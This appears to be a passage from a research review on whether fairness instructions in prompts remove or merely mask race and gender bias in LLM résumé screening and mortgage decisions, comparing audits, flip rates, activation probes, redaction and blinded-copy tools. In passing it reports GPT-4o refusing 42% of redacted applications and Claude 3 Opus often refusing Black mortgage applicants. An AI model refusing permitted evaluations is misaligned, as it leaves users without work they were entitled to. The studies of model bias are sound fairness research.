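The gap grew in every model, though only slightly in Gemma-2. The percentages for the three commercial models imply that they judged all 120 résumés in the Meta runs but only 111 in the bare ones, though nine extra résumés could hardly account for gaps this large. The gender gaps with the Meta prompt were mostly smaller, from 0.3 to 6.8 points in favour of women. GPT-4o already favoured women by 3.8 points with the bare prompt, so the instructions had not produced equal treatment even without the Meta material.

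Karvonen and Marks also tested a proxy for race, which the mortgage researchers had not done with their instruction. They replaced the names with membership of a college alumni group, using Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, for Black applicants and Georgetown and Emory for White ones. In the Meta prompt, all four downloadable models favoured the Howard and Morehouse versions, by about 2 to 8 points on average. The colleges may also differ in prestige and in other ways besides race, so this result is harder to attribute to race than the one with names.

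### More rejections leave more room for a gap

Part of the increase probably has little to do with the instructions. With the bare prompt, the models accepted between 75% and 95% of applicants. Acceptance rates that high can hide a small effect of race, as they probably did in GPT-4 Turbo's mortgage approvals. The Meta prompt made every model stricter.

The models whose acceptance rates fell most also tended to show the largest gaps, but strictness can't fully explain them. With the "hidden assumptions" text, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 82% of applicants in the Meta prompt, close to its average acceptance rate on the bare prompt, and still favoured Black applicants by 7.5 points. Claude's average gap still rises from about 0.1 to 0.4 when measured in log odds, as in the audit by Tamkin and colleagues.

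### Taking out the diversity language

Meta's careers page includes language about people from all backgrounds and the need for many voices, which a model might read as a request to favour minority applicants. Karvonen and Marks deleted the section containing such language and reran the three commercial models. The gaps in favour of Black and female applicants stayed about the same size. They also appeared with Palantir's text and a job in Texas.

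Even after the deletion, the Meta text still listed "Serve everyone" among the company's principles and included a line about levelling the playing field. Palantir's page promises an equal opportunity to learn and grow. The test shows that the tilt doesn't depend on the most explicit diversity language, but every company text still contained some language on that theme.

Such language does seem to affect some models. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote 20 pairs of job advertisements with the same job title. One advertisement in each pair used inclusive phrasing, and the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit". Most of the six small models they tested scored non-White candidates higher under the inclusive advertisement. An employer that pastes in its usual recruitment text may therefore unintentionally change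 the gap.

### One or two sentences of reasoning

Karvonen and Marks then asked the models to write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering. They report that this eliminated the racial gap in the Meta prompt and that the gap returned when they added the selection limit, but their tables show a less consistent pattern.

| Model | Meta prompt, yes or no only | With reasoning | With reasoning and selection limit |
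|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: gap (points) | 8.4 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: accepted | 49% | 87% | 47% |
| GPT-4o: gap (points) | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o: accepted | 59% | 80% | 20% |

Gemini fits the description well. GPT-4o's gap shrank with reasoning but favoured Black applicants under all four instructions, and adding the limit increased the gap by less than a point. The effect of reasoning on Claude is unclear because the yes-or-no figures come from Claude 4 Sonnet and the reasoning figures from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was 2.4 points with reasoning and 7.8 points with the limit added.

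Reasoning also greatly raised Gemini's and GPT-4o's acceptance rates, and the limit brought them back down, so here too the change in acceptance rates may explain part of the change in the gap. The written reasons never mentioned race or gender, even where the gap was large.

When few candidates are accepted, a gap of a few points can mean very unequal chances. Under the selection limit and the "hidden assumptions" text, GPT-4o accepted 6.3% of White versions and 12.6% of Black ones. The gap was only 6.3 points, but a Black version was twice as likely to get an interview.

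The models did not treat the limit as a quota. When the prompt included the General Motors text and the limit, and the models answered without reasoning, the four downloadable models still accepted between 59% and 77% of applicants. Each request contained a single résumé, so a model could not compare applicants and pick the best tenth. An employer that ranked its applicants might see a different gap.

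### The missing comparison

Every prompt in these experiments contains one of the four instructions. The appendices report results for each model and context under each instruction, but none without an instruction. Karvonen and Marks therefore measured how the gap changes with context while an instruction stays in place, but not the effect of the instruction itself in either context.

Gemini's gap in the Meta prompt was 8.4 points with the instructions included. If it would have been 20 points without them, the instructions removed more than half of it. If it would have been 8.4 points anyway, they had no effect. If it would have been zero, they created the gap, perhaps because a reminder about discrimination led the model to favour the groups people usually associate with it. The data fit all three possibilities, so they don't show that the instructions were useless. They do support the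 practical part of the claim, that an employer who adds one of these texts to a prompt like this can't count on equal treatment.

The same problem affects the bare prompt. Karvonen and Marks write that their instructions reduced bias to near zero there, but they have no measurement of bias without the instructions, so there may have been none to remove. Veldanda and colleagues had found no detectable racial gap on résumés from the same collection without any instruction. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, gave a modified version of the task to three small models, using 111 résumés, and found no significant gap in hiring rates. One of their models accepted only about half the applicants, so a high acceptance rate can't explain every such result.

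Other audits make it unlikely that the instructions caused the whole tilt. Gao and colleagues found that newer models tend to favour Black names under an ordinary hiring-manager prompt, though by 3 points at most. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, trace a similar tilt to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But neither audit used the Meta prompt, so we don't know how large the gap under that prompt would have been without an instruction. Testing this would take 444 more one-word answers from each model.

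### Japanese résumés with and without an instruction

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, ran the missing comparison for gender, in Japanese. They took 60 real American résumés from finance and healthcare and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the standard Japanese format. Five models scored each résumé for two jobs, either finance manager and secretary or doctor and nurse, under 12 male and 12 female first names, all with the surname Sato. The prompt named a fictional Japanese company and asked for scores from 1 to 10, including one for fit with Japanese workplace culture.

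With no instruction, résumés with female names scored an average of 0.162 points higher on the overall evaluation than résumés with male names. When the researchers told the models, in Japanese, to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender" and not to infer gender from the name, the average gap was still 0.137 points.

Hoffstedde and colleagues estimated that the instruction reduced the gap by 0.023 points, after allowing for differences between résumés, names and models. The margin of error runs from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. The instruction therefore probably removed at most about two-fifths of the gap and may have removed none.

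The researchers conclude that the instruction failed in all five models, and a gap did remain in each. But relative to the spread of the score differences, the gap shrank by a quarter in GPT-4o, about a fifth in Gemini 2.5 Flash and nearly half in DeepSeek-V3. It grew in Llama 3.3, where it could have been due to chance without the instruction but probably wasn't with it. The instruction may have helped a little in some models, but none of these changes is large enough to be sure of on its own.

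This is better evidence than the Meta runs that an instruction can leave most of a gap in place, because the gap was there before the instruction was added. It is weaker evidence that realistic context is the cause, because the researchers had no bare prompt to compare with. They also tried only one wording.

Removing the names worked much better. A privacy filter replaced each name with a placeholder before the prompt reached the model. In the four models that Hoffstedde and colleagues could compare, redaction cut the 0.139-point advantage of female names by 0.135 points. This result was close to guaranteed, because the two versions differed only in the name and redaction made them identical. Even so, 17% of the redacted pairs got different scores, which gives an idea of how much these models vary when the input stays the same.

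The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the redacted applications. The researchers attribute the refusals to a conflict between the placeholder and the model's safety filter. An employer using GPT-4o with redaction would have removed the gender signal but received no evaluation of those applications.

Most real résumés also contain demographic clues other than names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés set in Singapore and found that languages helped the models infer ethnicity and hobbies helped them infer gender.

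### A diversity statement and a request for reasons

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tried two other additions to a hiring prompt. They used 120 résumés, five from each of 24 fields, with either gendered first names or neutral names followed by pronouns. They asked seven models separately how qualified each applicant was, whether to hire them for one of a limited number of places, and what to pay them. The study grew out of a 2024 master's thesis, and its models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now old.

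Taken together, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Yet most suggested lower pay for women, by less than three cents on the dollar overall. Because these disparities run in opposite directions, an instruction that corrected one could easily fail to correct the other.

The first addition told the model to uphold the company's "values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" by judging everyone in a fair and unbiased way, and the second asked it for reasons. Neither addition consistently reduced the disparities, nor did the two together. In GPT-3.5, the diversity statement seems to have greatly enlarged the hiring gap. When pronouns were the signal, the difference between groups was consistent with chance under the plain prompt (p = 0.26), but adding the statement brought the p-value below 10⁻⁸⁰ on the same number of files.

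However, a diversity statement differs from an instruction to be impartial. The second half is a request for fairness, but a model could interpret the first half as a request to hire more women. If a model that already favours women responds by favouring them more, it may be following that perceived request. We can therefore infer little from this result about how a model would respond to a sentence that simply told it to ignore gender.

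Gerszberg and colleagues' way of scoring bias may also have hidden some real improvements. Their score is one minus the p-value, where the p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. A p-value of 0.04 scores 0.96 and one of 0.0001 scores 0.9999, so an addition to the prompt could halve a large gap and hardly change the score.

Asking for reasons also lowered the chance of being hired by 15% with gendered names and 26% with pronouns, and by 34% to 40% when the prompt also included the diversity statement. In the Meta experiments, by contrast, reasoning had made Gemini and GPT-4o more generous. *Small Changes, Big Impact* also found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and could amplify it in some models, so employers should not generally expect the improvement Karvonen and Marks saw in Gemini.

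### What defenders of instructions can reply

Defenders of these instructions can object that the results lack a comparison without the instruction. An instruction that leaves a gap of 8 points might still have removed most of a larger one. *RupeeBias* (2026), which audits economic guidance for Indian users, compared salary estimates and other answers with and without the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased". The sentence usually reduced the disparities, though it increased them in some models, including GLM 5.1. Economic guidance is a different task from hiring, but this comparison could detect an instruction that helped only partly.

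They can also object to the averages, because Karvonen and Marks combined four quite different texts in their main figures, one of which never asks for impartiality. The results for the Meta prompt alone, measured in points in favour of Black applicants, vary a good deal.

| Model | Legal reminder | Both directions | Hidden assumptions | Equity statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
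| Gemma-3 27B | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

In Mistral, the text that forbids discrimination in both directions left a gap of 4.1 points, while the other texts left gaps of 13 points or more. In GPT-4o, the short legal reminder left a gap of only 1.3 points. An employer that tested several wordings in its own prompt might find one that works.

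But no wording was consistently best. If the problem were that models don't treat favouring a disadvantaged group as discrimination, the two wordings that define it that way should have done best, but one has the lowest average and the other has the highest. Many of the differences may also be noise. If one pair in ten flips, each figure in the table has a margin of error of about 4 points, and picking the lowest of four noisy figures will make that wording look better than it is.

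The good results don't hold up well in other prompts either. Under the legal reminder, GPT-4o had a racial gap of only 1.3 points but a gender gap of 7.9. With reasoning and the selection limit added, the same reminder left a racial gap of 5.9 points and a gender gap of 13.1. Mistral's best wording lost nearly all its advantage over the legal reminder in the General Motors prompt with the limit, leaving a gap of 4.5 points compared with 5.0. An employer would have to test the exact prompt it meant to use, on both race and gender, and retest it whenever the company text or the number of places changed. Karvonen and Marks prefer activation editing, which changes the model's internal state directly. It kept the average racial gaps below 2.5 points, but it requires access that customers of commercial models don't usually have.

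## The view that instructions hide a disparity without removing it

Supporters and critics of impartiality instructions have mostly argued about whether they close the gap between groups. Other researchers worry that even if an instruction brings two groups' averages together, race or gender can still affect who gets the job or the loan.

An instruction removes a disparity if the signal no longer affects either the model's decisions on individual applications or the reasons it gives for them. It only masks the disparity if the measured gap shrinks while the signal still affects individual decisions, the stated reasons, or cases the audit did not cover.

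Acceptance rates for each group cannot show whether an instruction removed a disparity or only hid it, so an auditor has to test individual files with the instruction in place. If the disparity is gone, a file should get the same decision whichever group it signals, apart from the variation between repeated runs of an identical file. It should also get the same decision when the signal is taken out and the rest of the prompt is unchanged. If changing the signal still changes decisions more often than rerunning the same file does, the instruction has at best hidden the disparity.

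### Flips that cancel out

Suppose a model judges a White and a Black version of each of 1,000 files. Without an instruction, it accepts 700 files in both versions, 110 only as White and 10 only as Black, which is a gap of 10 points. With an instruction, it accepts the same number in both versions, but 60 only as White and 60 only as Black. Each group's acceptance rate is now 76%, so the gap is zero, but 120 applicants would still have got the opposite answer under the other name, as many as before.

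This could happen if the instruction led the model to slightly raise its assessment of every Black applicant. Some applicants who had been held back by their race would now pass, but so would some who had not been. The average disparity would disappear, but some applicants would still be rejected for having a Black name, and rejecting others for having a White name would not help them.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, report a case in which large differences between individual decisions cancelled out in the average. They asked the model Command-R to set mortgage rates and told it that it was a Black loan officer. Each application named either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University, where less than 1% of students identify as Black. The average rate was 4.57% for both, but the rates for the two versions of the same application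 differed by an average of 14 basis points, in one direction or the other. The prompt didn't tell the model to be impartial, so this case doesn't show that such an instruction makes differences cancel out.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) also recommends checking individual decisions, because a flip shows which decision was reversed and what change reversed it. In the paper's tests, the ratio of two groups' acceptance rates failed to locate the biased decisions. Those tests used only two datasets, one from outside hiring, and scoring programs that the researchers trained.

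### Separating flips from noise

A count of 120 flips means little unless we know how many would occur anyway. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this for medical decisions by having a model assess sixteen invented patients ten times each, with nothing changed between runs. Two runs on the same patient produced different decisions 8.7% of the time. The rate was lowest for moving the patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for urging caution with controlled drugs (17.9%). Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

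They also worked out how this variation combines with a real effect. For a yes-or-no decision on one file, the expected flip rate is

½(*f*₁ + *f*₂) + *δ*²

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the rates at which repeated runs disagree on each version, and *δ* is the difference between the two versions' chances of acceptance. If the White version has a 60% chance and the Black version 50%, repeated runs would disagree 48% of the time on the White version and 50% on the Black one, for an average of 49%. The ten-point difference between the versions adds only 0.1², or one percentage point, to that average.

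Race adds only the square of its effect on an applicant's chance of acceptance to the flip rate, so even large effects can be hard to see. If 8.7% of the 1,000 hiring files changed on a plain repeat, noise would account for 87 of the 120 flips. The remaining 33 are 0.033 of the files, and the square root of 0.033 is 0.18, so they are consistent with race typically moving an applicant's chance of acceptance by 18 percentage points. If half those shifts favoured White applicants and half favoured Black applicants, there would also be no gap between the groups' acceptance rates. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn that a flip rate within the noise is not evidence of fairness. To find such effects, an auditor has to run each version of a file many times or record the probability of a "yes" instead of the answer.

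Repeating the test does not reveal every irrelevant cause of flips. A model with its temperature set to zero might accept Emily every time and reject Anne every time, although both names signal a White woman. An auditor should therefore also test changes unrelated to group membership. Bellibatlu and colleagues include a sham attribute in their testing software as one such control. If swapping one White name for another also flipped 120 files, the model would be erratic, but the flips would not be evidence that it was responding to race.

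Few audits have counted flips with a fairness instruction in place. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) did so in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*. They had 18 models judge employees' performance from 3,000 real call transcripts, varying 13 attributes such as the employee's name, religion, politeness and past scores. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of yes-or-no judgements changed. Explicit fairness instructions made the judgements only modestly more consistent. That fits the masking view better than the removal view. However, a request for fairness doesn't clearly forbid a model from considering politeness or past performance, so some of the remaining flips may not violate the instruction.

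### Looking for race inside the model

Cook and Kazinnik, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City and Stanford University, make the best-known argument that prompts hide bias in lending. They tested five models that anyone can download, because researchers can inspect the internal states of such models. They simulated 197 realistic mortgage applications and made two versions of each, which differed in either the applicant's stated race or university.

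The argument starts from gaps in all five models. The table covers prompts with a full financial profile. A positive gap means the Black applicant or the Howard graduate got a higher interest rate. The percentages are the share of applications that got different rates in their two versions.

| Model | Race stated: gap (basis points) | Race stated: rates differed | University only: gap (basis points) | University only: rates differed |
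|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 22% | 4 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 17% | 16 | 14% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 23% | 1 | 11% |
| Command-R | 23 | 35% | 12 | 51% |
| Command-R+ | 16 | 42% | 12 | 26% |

When race was stated, four of the five gaps exceeded the 6.5 basis points that Popick's 2022 study of actual loans found after similar adjustments. The percentages are less reliable than the gaps because a later table in the same paper gives different counts for the same prompts. For the smaller Llama model with race stated, for example, it gives 24 applications instead of 43. Cook and Kazinnik do not explain the difference.

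Cook and Kazinnik next looked at how the models represent race. A language model processes text in successive layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. They fed the models pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence with "white" in place of "Black". They recorded how the activations differed within each pair and extracted the main pattern these differences shared. They could then measure how strongly the activations for any new text matched this race pattern.

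Mistral represented race mainly in its last few layers when deciding whether to approve a loan, but also in very early layers when setting an interest rate. The researchers take the early activity as a sign that race affects the interest rate in a more basic way. They then looked for the same race pattern in prompts that gave a university instead of a race. The match was strongest at the university's name, and in all five models Howard and Brigham Young shifted the activity in opposite directions. So a proxy for race appears to activate much the same internal representation as a stated race.

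From this they conclude that the bias is deeply embedded, and that changing the prompt "may mask bias without actually remediating it". They criticize the instruction "use no bias" from the mortgage audit by Bowen and colleagues, comparing it to asking a supplier for goods labelled defect-free without inspecting the factory.

### An inference about instructions

Cook and Kazinnik never added "use no bias" or any other impartiality instruction to a prompt. They infer from how the models behaved without such instructions that the instructions are weak, so their paper gives a reason to suspect masking but doesn't demonstrate it.

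The inference is open to doubt because a model can represent race without using it in its answer. It has to represent race to understand the sentence "the applicant is Black", and probably also to follow an instruction to ignore race. Cook and Kazinnik have evidence that race affects the answer when there is no instruction, since adjusting the activations along the race pattern reduced the differences in interest rates by about a third on average. They could have repeated that adjustment with "use no bias" in the prompt. If it still changed individual interest rates, race would still be affecting them. If it no longer changed them, the instruction would have blocked that influence, even with race still visible in the activations.

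The two universities used as proxies for race also differ in religion, since almost all of Brigham Young's students are members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Cook and Kazinnik did not test a pair of universities that differ in religion or prestige but have a similar racial make-up, so some of the differences in rates may have nothing to do with race.

One of their own experiments suggests that a few words in the prompt can have a large effect. They gave Mistral only an applicant's credit score and race, and varied the race of the loan officer it was told to play. As a white officer, it charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white ones. As a Black officer, it charged them 37 basis points less. With a full financial profile, it charged Black applicants more in both roles, by 14 basis points as a white officer and 7 as a Black officer. If changing one word can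 reverse a gap, an instruction might close it, but the gap might also reopen when another part of the prompt changes.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested more directly whether a model's biases survive a change of prompt. They gave four models sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, and recorded how much more often the models chose each occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They averaged the size of these differences, ignoring direction, so that a bias towards men in one occupation could not cancel a bias towards women in another. The pattern across 40 occupations was nearly the same whether the models continued a text or answered a multiple-choice question, with correlations of at least 0.94. None of the several debiasing prompts they tried worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

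The correlation can stay high even when the bias shrinks. If a prompt cut every occupation's bias to a tenth, the correlation would still be perfect. In the larger Llama 3 model, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers replaced plain text continuation with a question. The results show that the same occupations remain biased in the same directions, which is evidence against prompts removing the bias, but a prompt could still reduce the harm considerably.

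An instruction to avoid bias also depends on the model's ability to recognise bias. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that one small model, Llama 2 7B, labelled more than 90% of unbiased content as biased. They also found that the design of common bias tests often led models to give evasive answers, which can make debiasing look more successful than it is. A model given a yes-or-no hiring prompt can be evasive only by refusing to answer, as Claude 3 Opus often did for Black mortgage applicants.

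### Comparing decisions with blinded ones

Brian Christian and Matan Mazor of the University of Oxford tested instructions in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They measured success against the blinded decision, which the model makes without the signal. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests, uses a similar standard for recruitment. It counts a flip whenever a demographic cue changes the model's decision from the one it gave on a neutral version.

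A blinded decision shows what the model would do if it ignored the applicant's stated race and gender, since neither can have influenced it. The decision may still be wrong, because the model may undervalue a good candidate for reasons unrelated to race, and the blinded file may still contain proxies. Blinding also helps detect bias in a single case. When a model favours the Black version of an application over the White version, comparing the two can't show whether race helped one or hurt the other, but comparing each with a blinded version can.

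Christian and Mazor started from the 70 scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues had used on Claude 2.0. A language model had written the versions of each scenario separately, and when Christian and Mazor deleted the race words, 91% of the sets that should then have matched still differed. One scenario described 60-year-old military recruits as "elderly", "old" or "young" depending on their race and gender. These flaws may have distorted the disparities in the Claude 2.0 audit, but they are unlikely to explain why the disparities shrank when Tamkin and colleagues added an instruction, because the same flawed questions appeared with and without it.

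Christian and Mazor dropped five scenarios, including two in which "yes" was bad for the person concerned. They rewrote the other 65 as templates, so that versions differed only in race, gender and the related grammar. Two genders and four races gave 520 prompts. They added 65 blinded prompts, which left out race and gender and used "they" as the pronoun. They ran the prompts on GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model, neither of which is current. GPT-4.1's probabilities varied between identical requests, so they averaged them over 50 calls for each prompt.

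Like Tamkin and colleagues, they measured each response in log odds, in units called logits. Zero logits is a 50% probability of "yes". An increase of 3.85 logits would raise an applicant's probability of "yes" from 2% to 49%, nearly enough to change the answer, but would raise a probability of 98% only to 99.96%.

The table shows the average absolute difference between the model's response when race and gender are stated and its blinded response to the same scenario.

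| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B (logits) | GPT-4.1 (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate by race or gender | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what the decision would have been without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy supplied in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the responses further from the blinded ones. Asking the models what they would have decided without the information moved them furthest, more than doubling the distance in GPT-4.1 and quadrupling it in Qwen.

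The first three instructions reduced the models' average race and gender biases overall, though both models still favoured Black people and Qwen still favoured women. Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of the instructions. With the redacted copy, neither model had a detectable race or gender effect. An audit that measured only average differences between groups would have passed that method, although GPT-4.1's responses were nearly twice as far from the blinded ones as they had been with no instruction.

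### Correcting too far

Some individual scenarios provide stronger evidence of masking. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67 logits. When Christian and Mazor asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race or gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits. A gap of that size means that if the man's chance of a "yes" were 50%, the woman's would be 88%. Qwen shifted the other way in the same scenario, from favouring women by 0.22 logits with no instruction to favouring men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate.

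These reversals are differences between men and women under the same instruction, so a general change in strictness cannot explain them. In these scenarios, the instruction changes who benefits from the bias without removing it. If the instruction reverses the bias in some scenarios but not in others, the average across all of them can be close to zero. Masking of this kind clearly occurs, but Christian and Mazor do not report how many of the 65 scenarios reversed, so it is not known how common it is.

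They suggest a reason by analogy with people, who can't judge as if they had never learned a fact and can only try to correct for its influence. An instruction likewise leaves the applicant's race in the prompt, and a model that corrects for it may correct too little on one application and too much on another. GPT-4.1 overcorrected in a separate experiment on 60 disputes between a user and another person. It sided with the user by an average of 9.34 logits more than it would have if the other person had been asking. When it was told not to be biased in the user's favour, it leaned against the user by 5.94 logits.

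### When leniency looks like bias

An instruction that makes a model more lenient to everyone also moves its responses further from the blinded response, so greater distance does not by itself prove unequal treatment. Some results suggest this happened. Qwen was already more likely to say "yes" when race and gender were present, and all three instructions strengthened that tendency. GPT-4.1 also became more positive when told to ignore race and gender. With the redacted copy, GPT-4.1 was more positive than in the blinded condition and Qwen was more negative, which could explain much of the distance even if the models treated all groups the same.

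The comparison has this weakness because Christian and Mazor changed two things at once. Their blinded prompts left out race and gender, but they also left out the impartiality instruction. The missing control is to give the model the same instruction with the blinded files. Let *B* be the blinded response without the instruction, *B*′ the blinded response with it, and *R*′ the response when both the instruction and the applicant's race and gender are present. Then

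*R*′ − *B* = (*R*′ − *B*′) + (*B*′ − *B*)

The first bracket is the effect of race and gender when the prompt includes the instruction. The second is the effect of the instruction on an application that mentions neither race nor gender. Christian and Mazor report the average size of the left-hand side, which combines the two effects.

In this invented example, measured in logits, the instruction has one of two quite different effects.

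| | Blinded | White version | Black version | Average distance from the original blinded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Instruction makes the model lenient to everyone | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Instruction leaves race affecting the decision | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The distance doubles in both cases. In the first, all three versions have an 88% chance of a "yes" and race has no effect. In the second, the White version has a 73% chance and the Black version 95%. Comparing the White and Black versions with the instructed blinded response, which is 2.0 in the first case and 0.0 in the second, would reveal the difference.

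Running this control for the three plain instructions would add 195 prompts per model to the 2,145 already used with and without those instructions. The mortgage audit by Bowen and colleagues also lacked this control.

Christian and Mazor could answer part of the question with their existing data. They have eight versions of every scenario under each instruction, so they could measure the absolute difference between the White and Black versions of each scenario and compare it with the difference without an instruction. General leniency would mostly cancel out because it affects both versions. This comparison would not show whether mentioning any race at all changes the decision, so the blinded control is still needed.

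Even that control would be imperfect, because replacing "he" or "she" with "they" might affect the response for reasons other than removing information about gender. An instruction to ignore race could also change the decision on a file that never mentions race, perhaps by leading the model to guess it. An employer or lender could still run this check on its own prompt with a sample of applications. But it would need a reliable way to remove information about race and gender from them, and if it had one, it could simply use the blinded decisions.

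## The view that the information itself has to be removed

Some researchers think it is a mistake to show a model an applicant's race and then tell the model to ignore it. They would rather remove the information before it can affect the decision. An employer or lender can try to do this by deleting any signs of race from the application, by having a second copy of the model judge a version without them, or by changing the model's internal state while it runs.

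### Redaction and what it leaves behind

Redaction is the simplest method. Chen and Xiao (2026) note in *Beyond the Name* that public-sector recruiters already routinely remove names, gender and nationality from applications that people read. Redaction doesn't depend on how well the model follows instructions, because a name that isn't in the prompt can't affect the answer. This is why a privacy filter on Japanese résumés removed nearly all the advantage of female names.

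But an anonymised résumé still contains a good deal about the person. In the college test by Karvonen and Marks, the only sign of race was one line naming the applicant's alumni group. They matched each historically Black college with one of broadly similar academic standing in the same city. With the Meta prompt, that line produced a 7.6-point gap in favour of the historically Black colleges in both Gemma-3 12B and Mistral. This was about two-thirds to three-quarters of the gap produced by names, e-mail addresses and pronouns together.

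An employer could also delete colleges, as well as languages, which usually have their own line. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, languages seemed to be the main clue to ethnicity. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 at identifying ethnicity when the résumé listed languages and 0.13 when it did not. However, the researchers had already removed hobbies, volunteering and activities, so removing languages left no other clue. The test therefore can't show how much those other details would have revealed without the languages.

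Chen and Xiao therefore listed English as the only language on every résumé. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a short section on community work, activities and interests. In most versions, this section indicated one of five backgrounds (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese), sometimes explicitly and sometimes faintly. The downloadable models they tested named the intended background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the cue was explicit, but when it was faint, their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

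A filter that works field by field will miss clues like these, because they are spread through ordinary sentences. Even the writing style may be a clue. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) finds that prediction programs could still infer the applicant's gender from German résumés written by language models after the researchers had anonymised the text and neutralised its gendered wording.

A model that can work out an applicant's background won't necessarily use it. When Chen and Xiao had models score the same résumés against a job description, the minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models also shortlisted every candidate, so the shortlists could hardly have revealed a disparity. *Small Changes, Big Impact* did find a disparity when its 18 models compared each marked résumé with an unmarked version of the same one. The win rates of the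 best-treated and worst-treated groups differed by 6.5 points on average. Chinese men usually did best, while Indian and Malay applicants tended to do worst. The two studies used different countries, models and clues, so an employer can't assume either result holds for its own applicants.

Deleting more of the résumé also removes more relevant information. Membership of a robotics club may suggest technical interest as well as gender, and a second language is a qualification for many jobs. Lenders have a similar problem with a property's location, which may hint at the borrower's race but also affects the property's value.

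### Consulting a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor tried having the model do the redaction. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 a tool that sends any text to a fresh copy of the same model and returns the copy's answer. The copy has no access to the original conversation. The model can therefore remove race and gender from the question, send the rest to the copy, and get the answer it would have given without them.

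The models could choose whether to use the tool. The table shows how often they used it on applications that stated race and gender.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% |
| Do not discriminate by race or gender | 1% | 0% |
| Ignore race and gender | 30% | 24% |
| Say what the decision would have been without knowing them | 8% | 35% |

The plain request not to discriminate, which is probably what most employers would write, almost never led the models to consult the copy. The other two wordings may have worked better because they describe a state of ignorance that the tool can reproduce. Even so, neither model used the tool much more than a third of the time.

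The models also redacted imperfectly. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its queries, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of them under the "ignore" instruction and 18% under the last instruction. Qwen left pronouns in 78% and 65%, respectively, and stated the person's race in 7% to 8%. Some queries left out the question that the copy was supposed to answer.

To see what the models would do with a properly blinded answer, Christian and Mazor supplied the redactions themselves. They showed each model a conversation in which it had apparently sent a correct query and received a yes or a no. They then calculated its overall chance of a "yes":

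*P*(yes) = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Here *q* is the chance that the blinded copy says yes, *a* is the chance that the main model says yes after the copy says yes, and *b* is the chance that the main model says yes after the copy says no. Race and gender can't affect *q*, so they can affect the result only by making the main model more or less likely to follow the copy. Suppose *q* is 80% and *b* is 5%. If the main model accepts the copy's "yes" 99% of the time for one group and 90% for another, the groups' overall chances of a yes are 80% and 73%.

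Both models followed the copy in the great majority of cases, and neither had a detectable race or gender effect under any of the three instructions. Their decisions were also closer to the blinded ones than they had been with no instruction and no tool, an improvement that none of the instructions had produced alone.

Christian and Mazor don't report exactly how often a model deferred to its blinded copy for race and gender. In their experiment on users' disputes, GPT-4.1 followed the copy 79% of the time. It did so more often when the copy sided with the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%), so a model can still overrule the copy selectively. An auditor could at least see this, because the query and the copy's answer are recorded.

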